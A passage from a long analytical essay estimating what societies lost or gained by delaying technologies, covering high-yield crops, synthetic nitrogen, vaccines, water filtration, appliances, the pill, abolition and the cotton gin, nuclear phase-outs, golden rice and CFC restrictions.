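A ten-year delay beginning in 1965 would still have reduced income in 2010 by 17 percent, because breeders kept improving the varieties and farmers kept adopting them. New cereal varieties raised yields by about 1.3 percent a year from the date of release. This adds up to about 80 percent over the 45 years to 2010 but only 58 percent over 35 years, so yields would still have been 12 percent lower in 2010 after a late start. This calculation assumes that yields would have grown at the same rate after the delay. Breeders who started in 1975 would have known more genetics than those who started in 1965 and might have caught up, in which case the loss in 2010 would have been smaller.

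### How many people nitrogen fertilizer feeds

Crops need nitrogen, but most plants can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 percent of the air. The German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to turn it into ammonia in October 1908, and Carl Bosch scaled up the process for industry. Before that, farmers depended on manure, on limited natural deposits such as Chilean saltpeter, and on growing peas and beans, which add nitrogen to the soil.

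Smil's *Detonator of the population explosion* states that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be alive without ammonia synthesis. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimates that synthetic nitrogen fed 44 percent of the world's population in 2000 and 48 percent in 2008. More recent figures often rely on the same paper. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) keeps the share at 48 percent for every year after 2008, according to its data notes, though a separate estimate of 3.8 billion people in 2019 agrees with the series.

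Such an estimate depends heavily on how much food one assumes farmers would have grown without the fertilizer. Erisman and colleagues assumed that better seeds, machinery and everything else would have raised productivity by only 20 percent between 1950 and 2000. They calculate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. In a simplified version of their method, a 20 percent rise would have allowed a hectare to support 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28 people, so the other 2.02, or 47 percent, depended on synthetic nitrogen.

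| Rise in productivity without synthetic nitrogen | People fed per hectare | Share of people in 2008 who depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.28 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.85 | 34% |
| 80% | 3.42 | 20% |

The 20 percent figure may be too low, because Gollin and colleagues cite research in which high-yielding varieties typically produced at least 50 percent more than traditional ones with the same inputs. But a bigger harvest also takes more nitrogen out of the soil, and farmers would have struggled to replace it without fertilizer. Much of the gain from better seeds therefore depended on fertilizer, and much of the gain from fertilizer depended on seeds that could use it. Adding together the full losses from removing each one would count some of the same grain twice.

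The estimates also treat diets and farming practices as fixed. In 2005 agriculture used about 100 million metric tons of synthetic nitrogen, but people ate only 17 million tons in crops, meat and dairy products. Some of the rest went into producing meat, which takes more nitrogen than plant foods do, and much escaped into air and water. As fertilizer became plentiful, farmers wasted more of it, and the share of nitrogen that ended up in harvested cereals fell from about 80 percent in 1960 to about 30 percent in 2000. Erisman and colleagues think that better management could raise efficiency by half, which would deliver the same 17 million tons from about 67 million. If nitrogen had always been scarce, people would have eaten less meat and farmers would have wasted less, so the supply would have fed more people than these estimates imply.

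These adjustments would have helped, but probably not enough to replace synthetic nitrogen. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) considers the two main substitutes. Peas and beans yielded less than half as much as cereals in western Europe in the late nineteenth century, and people tend to eat fewer of them as they get richer. Manure mostly returns nitrogen that was already on the farm. Today's large supply doesn't show how much manure farmers could have used instead, because the animals eat crops grown with synthetic fertilizer.

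Population could also have adjusted. Erisman and colleagues credit synthetic nitrogen with supporting about 4 billion of the people born since 1908. Without it, many of these people would never have been born, so the figure doesn't mean that 4 billion people would have starved. But Gollin and colleagues estimate that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, because poorer families would have had more children. Both estimates could be right, since a moderate shortage of food may keep families poor and birth rates high, while a severe one limits how many people can survive.

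Haber was probably replaceable. He said in his Nobel lecture that the growing need for nitrogen was clear, and others had already found ways to take it from the air, though these used far more energy. Fertilizer therefore seems to have been close to inevitable and very hard to do without. A ten-year delay from 1908 would have reduced the food supply much less than ten years without fertilizer after 1960, when farmers were using far more of it.

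An early delay might even have saved lives. The Allies cut Germany off from Chilean saltpeter in the First World War, and Erisman and colleagues think the Allies might have won quickly if German factories could not have made explosives from synthetic ammonia. They link such explosives to 100 to 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars. But armies without these explosives would have used other weapons, so this figure overstates the harm for the same reason that comparing railroads only with wagons overstates the benefit of railroads.

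### What the vaccine estimate assumes

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a program in 1974 to bring childhood vaccines to every country. Shattock, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, combined 22 models of 14 diseases and estimated that vaccination had prevented 154 million deaths by 2024, including 146 million among children under five. Measles vaccine accounted for 94 million of the total and tetanus vaccine for 28 million. They also attributed 40 percent of the fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccination.

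The study's baseline is a world in which nobody receives any of these vaccines after 1974. The study assumes that smallpox is still absent from this world and leaves out vaccines against COVID-19, influenza and cervical cancer, so the estimate is low in these respects. But the baseline also takes vaccines away from rich countries that were using them before the WHO program began, and many countries would have vaccinated their children without the program. The estimate therefore measures the value of vaccination and not, as some of the paper's wording suggests, the value of the program.

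The baseline also takes little account of other responses. If measles had kept killing children on this scale, governments would probably have spent more on treating and isolating patients. This would have prevented some deaths, but no other available measure was nearly as effective as a vaccine that stops most children from catching the disease.

WHO funded the study, which has no usable margin of error because the researchers could not include the uncertainty from every underlying model in the total. Two other studies give ranges for deaths prevented by vaccination against ten diseases between 2000 and 2030. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* puts the total at 69 million in 98 countries (range 52 to 88 million). *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* puts it at 97 million (range 80 to 120 million). The second study covers more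 countries and counts each prevented death in the year of the vaccination, so the two totals don't measure quite the same thing. All the estimates reach tens of millions, though the exact number is uncertain.

### McKeown's argument that medicine came too late

In the 1960s and 1970s the British physician Thomas McKeown argued that medicine had contributed little to the earlier fall in death rates in England and Wales, which began decades before doctors had effective drugs for most infections. He thought sewers and clean water could not explain most of the decline either, because so much of it was in deaths from airborne diseases. He concluded that people had become more resistant to disease because they were better fed.

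Tuberculosis in the United States shows why the argument from timing is persuasive. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary of research by the economists Anderson, Charles and Rees, reports that the disease killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 71 in 1930. No drug could cure it in those years. A large public campaign built sanatoriums and banned spitting. The economists used records from more than 500 municipalities to test whether the campaign explained the fall. Opening a state sanatorium reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by almost 4 percent, and requiring doctors to report cases had a modest effect. Most of the other measures seem to have done little.

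The case for nutrition is weaker than the case against medicine. McKeown credited nutrition largely by ruling out the alternatives, so his conclusion depends on whether he considered all of them and judged them correctly. Clean water could also have reduced deaths from airborne diseases, since a child weakened by repeated diarrhea is more likely to die of pneumonia. Many later scholars therefore gave public health most of the credit.

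McKeown's argument is hard to apply to vaccines after 1974. Better fed and nursed children are less likely to die of measles, so part of the fall in measles deaths would have happened without a vaccine. Shattock and colleagues allowed for this decline in the risk of dying from an infection and still found that the measles vaccine prevented more deaths than any other vaccine they studied.

### The water filtration estimates

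The best-known evidence on public health comes from *The role of public health improvements in health advances*, in which Cutler and Miller (2005) studied 13 American cities that began filtering and chlorinating their water at different times between 1900 and 1936. Total mortality in these cities fell by 30 percent over the period, and infant mortality fell by 62 percent. They attributed 43 percent of the fall in total mortality and 74 percent of the fall in infant mortality to clean water.

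Cutler and Miller later lowered both figures in an erratum, explaining that they had divided a change in logarithms by a change in percent. Clean water had lowered the logarithm of infant mortality by 0.46, which is a fall of 37 percent, not 46 percent. Dividing 37 by 62 gives a share of 59 percent. The same correction reduced the share for total mortality to 41 percent.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, then found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the original data were wrong. With the correct counts, filtration reduced infant deaths by about 12 percent instead of 35 percent, which would explain only about a fifth of the decline. Cutler and Miller (2020) accepted these corrections but maintained that clean water explained 38 percent of the fall in total mortality.

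The remaining dispute is mostly about how many people lived in each city between censuses. Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau published at the time, which for 1910–17 relied on population forecasts. The forecast for Detroit in 1917 was slightly over 600,000 people, but a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives over 800,000. The low forecast raises Detroit's calculated death rate from 1,405 to 1,894 per 100,000. Using census-based populations throughout roughly halves the estimated effect of filtration on total mortality. Cutler and Miller call the choice debatable, but Detroit's figures support their critics. When Anderson and colleagues also corrected the filtration dates and added more years and cities, filtration accounted for only 8 to 14 percent of the decline, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

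Still, filtration reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12 percent across 25 cities and sharply reduced deaths from typhoid. A city that delayed it by ten years would have lost children it could have saved. But infant mortality would have fallen a long way without filtration, for reasons that Anderson and colleagues call "only dimly understood". Their data begin in 1900, when the decline was already well under way, so they don't settle what sewers and other public works achieved in the nineteenth century.

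### Which delays cost the most

The harm from a delay again depends on how good the substitutes are and how long the wait lasts. Farmers waiting for high-yielding wheat still had ordinary wheat, while parents waiting for a measles vaccine had little to protect their children except good food and nursing. Fertilizer also had poor substitutes, but other chemists were working on the same problem, so the wait might have been short. The wait for high-yielding crops might have been long because few other breeders were working on a similar scale.

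Delay also does more harm when people can't recover what they lose while they wait. A country that adopts better seeds ten years late can sometimes catch up by starting with the latest varieties. Its people don't get the ten poor years back, but most live to enjoy the higher income that follows. A child who dies of measles gains nothing from a vaccine that arrives the next year. The 154 million deaths that vaccination prevented over 50 years come to about 3 million a year. At that rate, five years without vaccines would have meant about 15 million more deaths. Each death prevented added 66 years of full health on average, so about a billion years of healthy life would have been lost.

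This is why opponents of delay often count deaths, whether they are defending golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, or arguing against a pause in AI. The count should exclude deaths that available substitutes would have prevented and subtract deaths that the technology would cause, since those are equally permanent.

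## Whether rights and freedoms depended on technology

Economists could use records of harvests and deaths to estimate what people lost while waiting for better seeds or a vaccine. People also credit inventions with gains in freedom, but no comparable records exist for those gains. In 1912 Thomas Edison predicted that electricity would save the housewife from drudgery, and later writers have made similar claims for the contraceptive pill. Some have argued that even the end of slavery was a by-product of industrialization. Edgerton doubted that new devices brought the liberation their makers promised. But if rights depend on particular inventions, a society that holds one back could lose moral progress as well as income.

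### Appliances and married women's jobs

About 5 percent of married American women had paid jobs in 1900, and about half did in 1980. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) argues that household technology was a major cause of this increase. In 1890 the average household carried 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year. In a study of farm wives in 1945–46, a Mrs. Verett took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load of laundry without electricity and 4.5 hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, the washing took her 41 minutes and the ironing 1.75 hours.

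Their estimate comes from a mathematical model in which each couple decides whether to buy a set of appliances and whether the wife should take a full-time job. Appliances get about 8 percent cheaper every year, and women's pay rises from 48 to 59 percent of men's. Housework takes 58 hours a week without the appliances and 18 with them. The table gives the share of married women who eventually work in each version of the model.

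| | Women's relative pay stays at its 1900 level | Women's relative pay rises to its 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| No modern appliances | 0% | 10% |
| Modern appliances | 28% | 51% |

Greenwood and colleagues credit appliances alone with 28 of the 51 points, which is what appliances would have added if women's relative pay had never risen. But pay did rise. In the model, with that rise but no appliances, 10 percent of married women work, so 41 of the 51 points depend on appliances. By the same reasoning, 23 points depend on the rise in pay. The 41 and 23 add up to more than 51 because 13 points required both changes, just as some grain required both better seeds and fertilizer.

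The weakest part of the model is the 40-hour fall in housework, which comes from the economist Stanley Lebergott. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, Ramey (2008) checked Lebergott's sources and found that he had used the wrong table from a 1917 dissertation. The table gave the combined hours of everyone who worked in the home, including servants, as 102 a week, while the housewives themselves worked 56. Using diaries of how people spent their days, Ramey estimates that women aged 18 to 64 did 47 hours of housework a week in 1900 and 41 in 1965. Ramey counts childcare and Lebergott did not, but that probably can't explain the gap between a fall of 6 hours and one of about 40.

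Ramey also used the 1965 diaries to work out how a housewife's hours depended on her children and schooling, and then applied the formula to families of the 1920s. It predicted 51.8 hours a week, and the women had actually worked 52.7. So a housewife in 1965 worked about as long as one with a similar family had forty years earlier, despite having far more appliances.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) had already offered an explanation in *More Work for Mother*: the devices mainly replaced work that men, children and servants used to do, and standards of cleanliness kept rising. By her account, a housewife in 1950 could do alone what had taken a staff of three or four in 1850. Mokyr adds that women had learned how hygiene and nutrition protected their families' health, which gave them a reason to do more housework.

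In economic theory, appliances don't necessarily free up time, because a family with a washing machine can either wash the same clothes in less time or wash its clothes more often. In Ramey's version of the standard model, cheaper appliances shift women's time toward paid work only if the elasticity of substitution between appliances and labor is above 1, which roughly means that machines replace housework easily. If the elasticity is below 1, paid work falls relative to housework.

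However, Ramey's housewives are by definition women with little or no paid work, so their steady hours don't show what appliances did for women who took jobs. In a 1935 survey, 69 married women in Rhode Island who worked about 40 hours a week outside the home averaged 25 hours of housework. Appliances may have allowed more families to manage on 25 hours, even if women who stayed at home used them to keep a cleaner house.

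Comparisons of real households give some support to the idea that household technology helped women take jobs. Cardia (2007), in *Household Technology*, used the 1940 and 1950 censuses and found that women's employment rose with indoor plumbing but not with refrigerators, which is plausible because carrying water took a great deal of time. In the 1960s the share of married women with jobs rose from 33 to 43 percent, while the share of households with washers, dryers and freezers rose from 11 to 28 percent, according to the University of Notre Dame. But a wife's wages also make appliances easier to afford, so the two would rise together even if appliances had no effect on employment. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* addresses this problem by using appliance ownership among single women in each state to predict ownership among married women there. It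 attributes much of the rise in employment to appliances, though states where single women owned more appliances may also have differed in other ways that affected women's employment.

The Greenwood model also assumes that wives do all the housework, so it leaves out husbands' labor, an important substitute for appliances. Ramey finds that men's housework rose by 13 hours a week between 1900 and 2005. Even without washing machines, more women could have taken jobs if their husbands had done more of the laundry, which would have required a change in attitudes but no invention. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* describes a rival view that social norms and new kinds of jobs brought women into paid work. Greenwood and colleagues don't dispute that these mattered, and concede that it may never be possible to measure each cause precisely. Plumbing and appliances probably helped, but the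 model's figure of 41 points out of 51 is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how much.

### The pill and the age of consent

American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and married women took it up quickly. Young single women mostly had to wait until the late 1960s or later, because in many states an unmarried woman under 21 needed a parent's consent. Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, point out that the share of female college graduates entering professional programs rose sharply just after 1970, and that these women began to marry later at about the same time. They argue that the pill made long training less risky, since a woman could start law or medical school without expecting a pregnancy or an early marriage to interrupt it.

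Many things changed around 1970, so the timing alone proves little. Goldin and Katz therefore compared states that gave young women access to contraception at different times, and Bailey used a similar strategy to study women's employment. Between 1960 and 1976, many states gave people aged 18 to 21 the legal rights of adults, including the right to consent to medical care. Legislators weren't trying to spread contraception, so the dates of these laws should have little to do with how many young women in a state wanted careers.

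Suppose the share of women who marry before 19 falls from 30 to 22 percent in a state that changes its law, and from 30 to 25 percent in a state that doesn't. The second state's 5-point fall must have some other cause, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 3 points of the first state's 8-point fall. Using comparisons like this, Bailey found that early access to the pill led women to have children later and do more paid work.

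Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, found two problems with this research. First, earlier studies disagreed about when young women gained access to the pill in 35 of 51 jurisdictions (the states plus the District of Columbia). Myers checked the statutes and court rulings and found dates that differed from Goldin and Katz's in 27 jurisdictions and from Bailey's in 20. Second, many states began letting young women consent to abortion and to the pill at around the same time. The earlier studies had accounted for whether abortion was legal, but not for whether a minor could get one without telling her parents.

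Once Myers separated the effects of the pill from those of legal abortion, access to the pill had little or no effect on how many women married or gave birth young. Legal abortion reduced the share of women who gave birth before 19 by 2.8 percentage points, or by 5.0 points where minors could consent to it themselves. It reduced the share who married before 19 by 4.1 points, or by 5.5 where minors could consent. Most of the fall in marriage seems to have come from fewer marriages after unplanned pregnancies. Myers suggests that the pill made pregnancy less likely for each teenager who was having sex, but that more teenagers had sex, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. The published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), reaches the same conclusion about marriage and motherhood, but credits the pill with fueling the sexual revolution.

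This is strong evidence against one route by which the pill could have changed women's lives, but there are others. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* argues that a young woman who knows she can control when she has children may stay in school longer, even if she would not have become pregnant without contraception. Myers studied marriage and births, so her results don't rule this out.

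These studies compare women who could get the pill at 18 with women who had to wait until 21, or until their state changed its law. They therefore measure the effect of a short delay for one group, not what would have happened if nobody had invented the pill. The comparison leaves out any effect the pill had on all states at once, such as changing what employers expected of women. The delay seems to have had little effect on early marriage and births, and legalizing abortion, which doctors already knew how to perform, mattered more.

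### Whether industry ended slavery

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in its colonies. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that it did so for economic reasons. In his account, profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, and industrialists turned against slavery once it no longer served their interests. If Williams was right, abolition depended more on industrial technology than on conscience, and would have come without a moral campaign.

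Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it, so Britain acted against its own economic interest. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, reprinted in *The Abolishment of Slavery and the British Empire* (2023), the philosopher William MacAskill considers this the most convincing answer to Williams. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown largely agrees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says slavery had become less profitable in some colonies, such as Barbados, but was still flourishing in many others. He knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. In 1833 Parliament had to compensate slaveholders on a massive scale.

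This evidence counts against the claim that slavery was already dying, but industry and abolition may still have been linked. Both began in Britain within the same few decades, and Brown thinks historians still haven't worked out how they were connected.

Brown argues that abolition depended on a political movement that was unlikely to form. People in many earlier societies thought slavery was wrong, and enslaved people escaped and rebelled wherever they could, but nobody had organized a campaign to abolish it. During the American Revolution, each side blamed the other for slavery, which made it a political issue. In 1787 a group that included Quakers and the young Thomas Clarkson founded a society to end the British slave trade. Once the movement existed, campaigners could keep trying until politics favored them, as it did after a change of government in 1806 and a reform of Parliament in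 1832.

It is less clear how unlikely abolition was. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the nineteenth-century changes were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth. But in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says only that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, and declines to call it unlikely. He thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. According to *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, MacAskill calls abolition "at least arguably" contingent. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) reports that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. That is much weaker than the claim that slavery would probably still exist without the movement.

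Other people might also have ended slavery in other ways. Enslaved people in Haiti overthrew it themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and the northeastern American states turned against it after their own revolution, so Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or pressure seems too strong. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for neglecting revolution, war and the buying out of slaveowners. These alternatives make the end of slavery less dependent on Clarkson and his allies, but no more dependent on machines.

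Brown also doubts that machines would have ended slavery later by making forced labor less useful. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite mechanization, because slaveholders also used people as servants, soldiers and officials, and exploited them sexually, and better farm machines would not have replaced any of this. He also rejects the idea that industrial wealth would have made people more humane, since the richest European countries of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery. His examples show that wealth is not enough, but they can't rule out a slower effect over several generations.

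### The cotton gin

The *cotton gin*, a machine that separates cotton fiber from its seeds, seems to have strengthened slavery. Eli Whitney, who patented his in 1794, thought that reducing the labor of processing cotton might help to end slavery, according to Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004). A worker removing the seeds by hand needed several hours to produce a pound of fiber, while one gin could produce up to fifty pounds a day. But Baptist (2019), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, points out that enslaved people still had to clear the land, grow the cotton and pick it by hand. Cheaper processing made that work more profitable, so planters wanted more enslaved people to do it.

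The spread of slavery to new land is better evidence that the cotton gin strengthened slavery than the growth in the number of enslaved people. The National Archives counts six slave states in 1790 and 15 in 1860. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from 697,624 to nearly four million between those years, but this was less than sixfold growth, while the country's whole population grew about eightfold, partly through immigration.

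Growers already had machines for cleaning cotton before Whitney's gin, so removing seeds by hand is the wrong baseline for judging it. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* describes earlier gins that used rollers, including a self-feeding one that Joseph Eve introduced in 1788. Most growers used a foot-powered gin, even for the short-fibered cotton that Whitney's gin is famous for cleaning. AI Impacts estimates that Whitney's gin increased the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day by about as much as 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate. Some growers kept using their foot gins for another sixty years.

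American cotton output was already growing fast before Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin in 1793, and it continued on a similar path afterward. Growth might still have stalled without the gin, and the expansion of slavery may have depended on cheap ginning. But it probably didn't depend on Whitney himself, because so many mechanics copied and improved his design almost immediately that somebody else would probably have built a similar machine before long.

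The cotton gin's effect on slavery also depended on the law. Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States* argues that growing cotton, unlike growing sugar, did not technically require slave labor. If the new Constitution had abolished slavery in 1790, family farmers might have settled the cotton region as they settled Ohio, and the gin would have raised their incomes. Slavery spread because slaveholders already owned people and were looking for profitable work for them.

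### Why these estimates are less certain

Fogel could estimate the value of railroads because shippers paid published rates. Nobody sells the freedom to choose a career, so it has no price from which to calculate a social saving. Enslaved people had prices, but these reflected what buyers expected to gain from their labor and did not measure what freedom was worth to the people enslaved. An economist who added up everyone's monetary gains and losses could even count emancipation mainly as a loss to slaveholders.

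Researchers studying rights also have very few independent cases to compare, whereas Donaldson and Hornbeck could compare American counties and Gollin and colleagues could compare crops within 90 countries. After 1807 British diplomats and warships pressed other countries to give up the slave trade, so the later abolitions are not independent tests of what causes abolition. Researchers studying the pill can compare 51 jurisdictions, but most of these jurisdictions changed their laws within a few years of each other, during a national change in attitudes.

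Technology and values also change each other. Women with jobs bought appliances, and appliances made it easier to take a job. The pill may have changed attitudes to sex, and changing attitudes led more young women to want the pill. When two causes make each other more effective, there is no single right way to divide the credit. This is true even in a model where every number is known, as with the 13 points that needed both appliances and higher pay.

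### Rights while a technology waits

Abolition is the best evidence that people can win a major right without a new invention. Campaigners relied on pamphlets, petitions and votes in Parliament, and they won while slavery was still profitable. Courts and legislatures also changed young women's access to abortion. So holding back one technology doesn't necessarily stop progress in rights, especially where the obstacle is a law.

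But these changes all took place in countries where technology in general was advancing quickly, so they don't show whether rights would keep improving if most technology stopped advancing, or if people became poorer. Some rights are also of little use without the practical means to exercise them. A woman who had to carry thousands of gallons of water a year might have had the legal right to take a job but not the time, unless her family shared the work. Delaying plumbing would probably have kept many women at home for longer.

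New technology can also set rights back, and people may not foresee this, as Whitney didn't. A government that delays a technology could therefore delay a gain in freedom or prevent a loss, depending partly on who would control the technology and what the law would let them do with it. If the delay postpones a right, the loss is hard to make up later. Almost fifty years passed between the founding of the British antislavery society and emancipation, which came too late for the people who died enslaved in those years.

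## What happened when societies held a technology back

Fogel had to imagine an America without railroads, but some countries really have gone without a technology because they banned it, closed it down or delayed its approval. These cases of restraint are direct evidence of what people lose. Researchers still need a counterfactual, because they now have to estimate what would have happened *with* the technology. The comparison is

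net loss from restraint = what the technology would have given − what its replacement gave − harm avoided

In the earlier example, a technology gives people 40 units of welfare a year and the best substitute gives 30. Going without the technology leaves people 6 units a year worse off if it would also have done 4 units of harm, but 5 units better off if it would have done 15. People who support a ban often forget that the substitute may also do harm, which has to be subtracted from its 30 units.

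### Closing nuclear plants

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The German government reacted by shutting almost half of Germany's reactors at once and ordering the rest to close by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate the effects of the shutdown. Most of the replacement power came from coal plants and imports.

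An early version of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of this came from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. The published version lowers the estimate to €3 to €8 billion a year, and deaths from air pollution still account for most of the cost.

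The closures avoided the risk of a nuclear accident in Germany. To kill as many people as the extra pollution, the reactors would have had to cause an average of 1,100 deaths a year if they had stayed open, equivalent to an accident that killed 11,000 people every ten years. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers could think the closures worthwhile only if they greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

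The baseline's main weakness is that we don't know how long the reactors would have stayed open. A 2002 law already required Germany to close all of them, probably by the early 2020s, and Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives only in late 2010. Germany lost a decade or more of nuclear power if the 2011 decision is compared with that extension, but much less if it is compared with the older law, under which some of the oldest reactors had only a few years left. The annual estimate could be right in both cases, but the total would be very different.

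Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it strengthened political support for wind and solar power. If so, some of Germany's wind turbines and solar panels count as a benefit of the phase-out. But to make up for the lost reactors, they would have had to displace as much coal as the reactors could have, and Germany could have built them while keeping its reactors.

Japan also stopped its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi) found that people then used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the total was about 4,600.

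Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with the toll of the accident itself, about 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They conclude that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident did. The correct comparison is with the harm from future accidents, because the closures could prevent only that. The shutdown still does badly by this test. To offset about 1,140 deaths a year, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima every 14 months.

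The estimate for Japan also counts the effects of the price rise as effects of the shutdown, but the government could have prevented many of the deaths by subsidizing heating for old people. Even without a general shutdown, some reactors would have stopped running because they needed inspections and repairs after the earthquake. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from air pollution, which made up most of the harm in Germany.

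Both countries lost more than a country without reactors would, because they had already paid for construction, which is most of the cost of nuclear power.

### The delay of golden rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 1999 scientists developed a prototype of golden rice, which contains beta-carotene that the body turns into vitamin A. No country had approved it for farming by 2014, when *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman) estimated what India had lost by waiting.

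Wesseler and Zilberman measured the loss from delaying golden rice in India in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. India loses about 2.3 million DALYs a year to vitamin A deficiency. On pessimistic assumptions about how well golden rice would work, it would have prevented about 204,000 of these, or 9 percent. A delay from 2002 to 2012 therefore led to the loss of about 2 million DALYs. Wesseler and Zilberman reduced this to 1.4 million by discounting later years at 3 percent a year. At $500 per DALY, a deliberately low value, the delay cost about $707 million.

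They also asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared from golden rice for the delay to make sense. Suppose it expected to find out in about ten years whether its fears were justified, and thought there was an even chance that they weren't. It should then have waited only if the feared harm was greater than

net benefit of golden rice × (μ + (1 − q) × h) ÷ (μ + h)

Here μ is the annual discount rate (2.955 percent), h is the chance each year of getting an answer (10 percent), and q is the chance that the fears are unfounded (50 percent). The formula multiplies the net benefit of $2.76 billion by 0.61. The government must therefore have acted as if golden rice might do at least $1.7 billion of harm, about 85 times the cost of running the program. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as a measure of the opponents' power.

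All of these estimates assume that farmers could have planted golden rice in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call this "silly" in an article quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). As late as 2017, the International Rice Research Institute said that breeders still had to put the trait into varieties suited to Asian farms, and researchers had to show that the rice improved people's vitamin A levels in ordinary conditions. Stone, who had visited the institute regularly, reported in Washington University in St. Louis' *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth* that the best golden varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice and nobody had yet submitted them to regulators.

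Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that 2002 was the date rice breeders and genetic engineers had expected, and that regulation was one reason the breeding took so long. Regulators approve each insertion of the new genes separately, and each approval is expensive, so breeders chose a single insertion and crossed it into one local variety after another. With looser rules, they could have tried many insertions in many varieties at once and been more likely to find a good one early.

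This is a reasonable explanation for part of the delay, but it doesn't establish that the rice would have been ready in 2002. If technical problems alone would have delayed it until 2007, the undiscounted loss by 2012 falls by half, to about 1 million DALYs. If they would have delayed it until 2012, regulation had caused no loss in India by that date.

The critics also point to substitutes, such as the conventional nutrition programs that halved vitamin A deficiency among children in the Philippines. Stone and Glover surveyed and interviewed more than 115 rice farmers there and concluded that many of the families at risk had no land for rice, and that most commercial farmers wouldn't grow golden rice. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that they chose India because the alternatives had not solved the problem there. They are right that success in the Philippines doesn't help children in India,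 but getting the rice to poor families could be difficult in either country.

The Philippines later provided a clearer case of restraint, because its regulators no longer thought the rice unready and the government had permitted commercial planting in July 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, according to PhilRice, the government institute responsible for the crop. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects. The ruling was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it, and government projects to promote the rice had stopped. Meanwhile Philippine farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of genetically engineered corn, so the country had not rejected genetic engineering in general. It was blocking a crop meant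 mainly for poor children while allowing one that was profitable for farmers.

### Gases that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop production almost entirely by 1996 and that poorer countries would have until 2010.

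Atmospheric scientists have simulated the "world avoided", in which nobody restricts CFCs. In the best-known simulation, published in 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues assumed that production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

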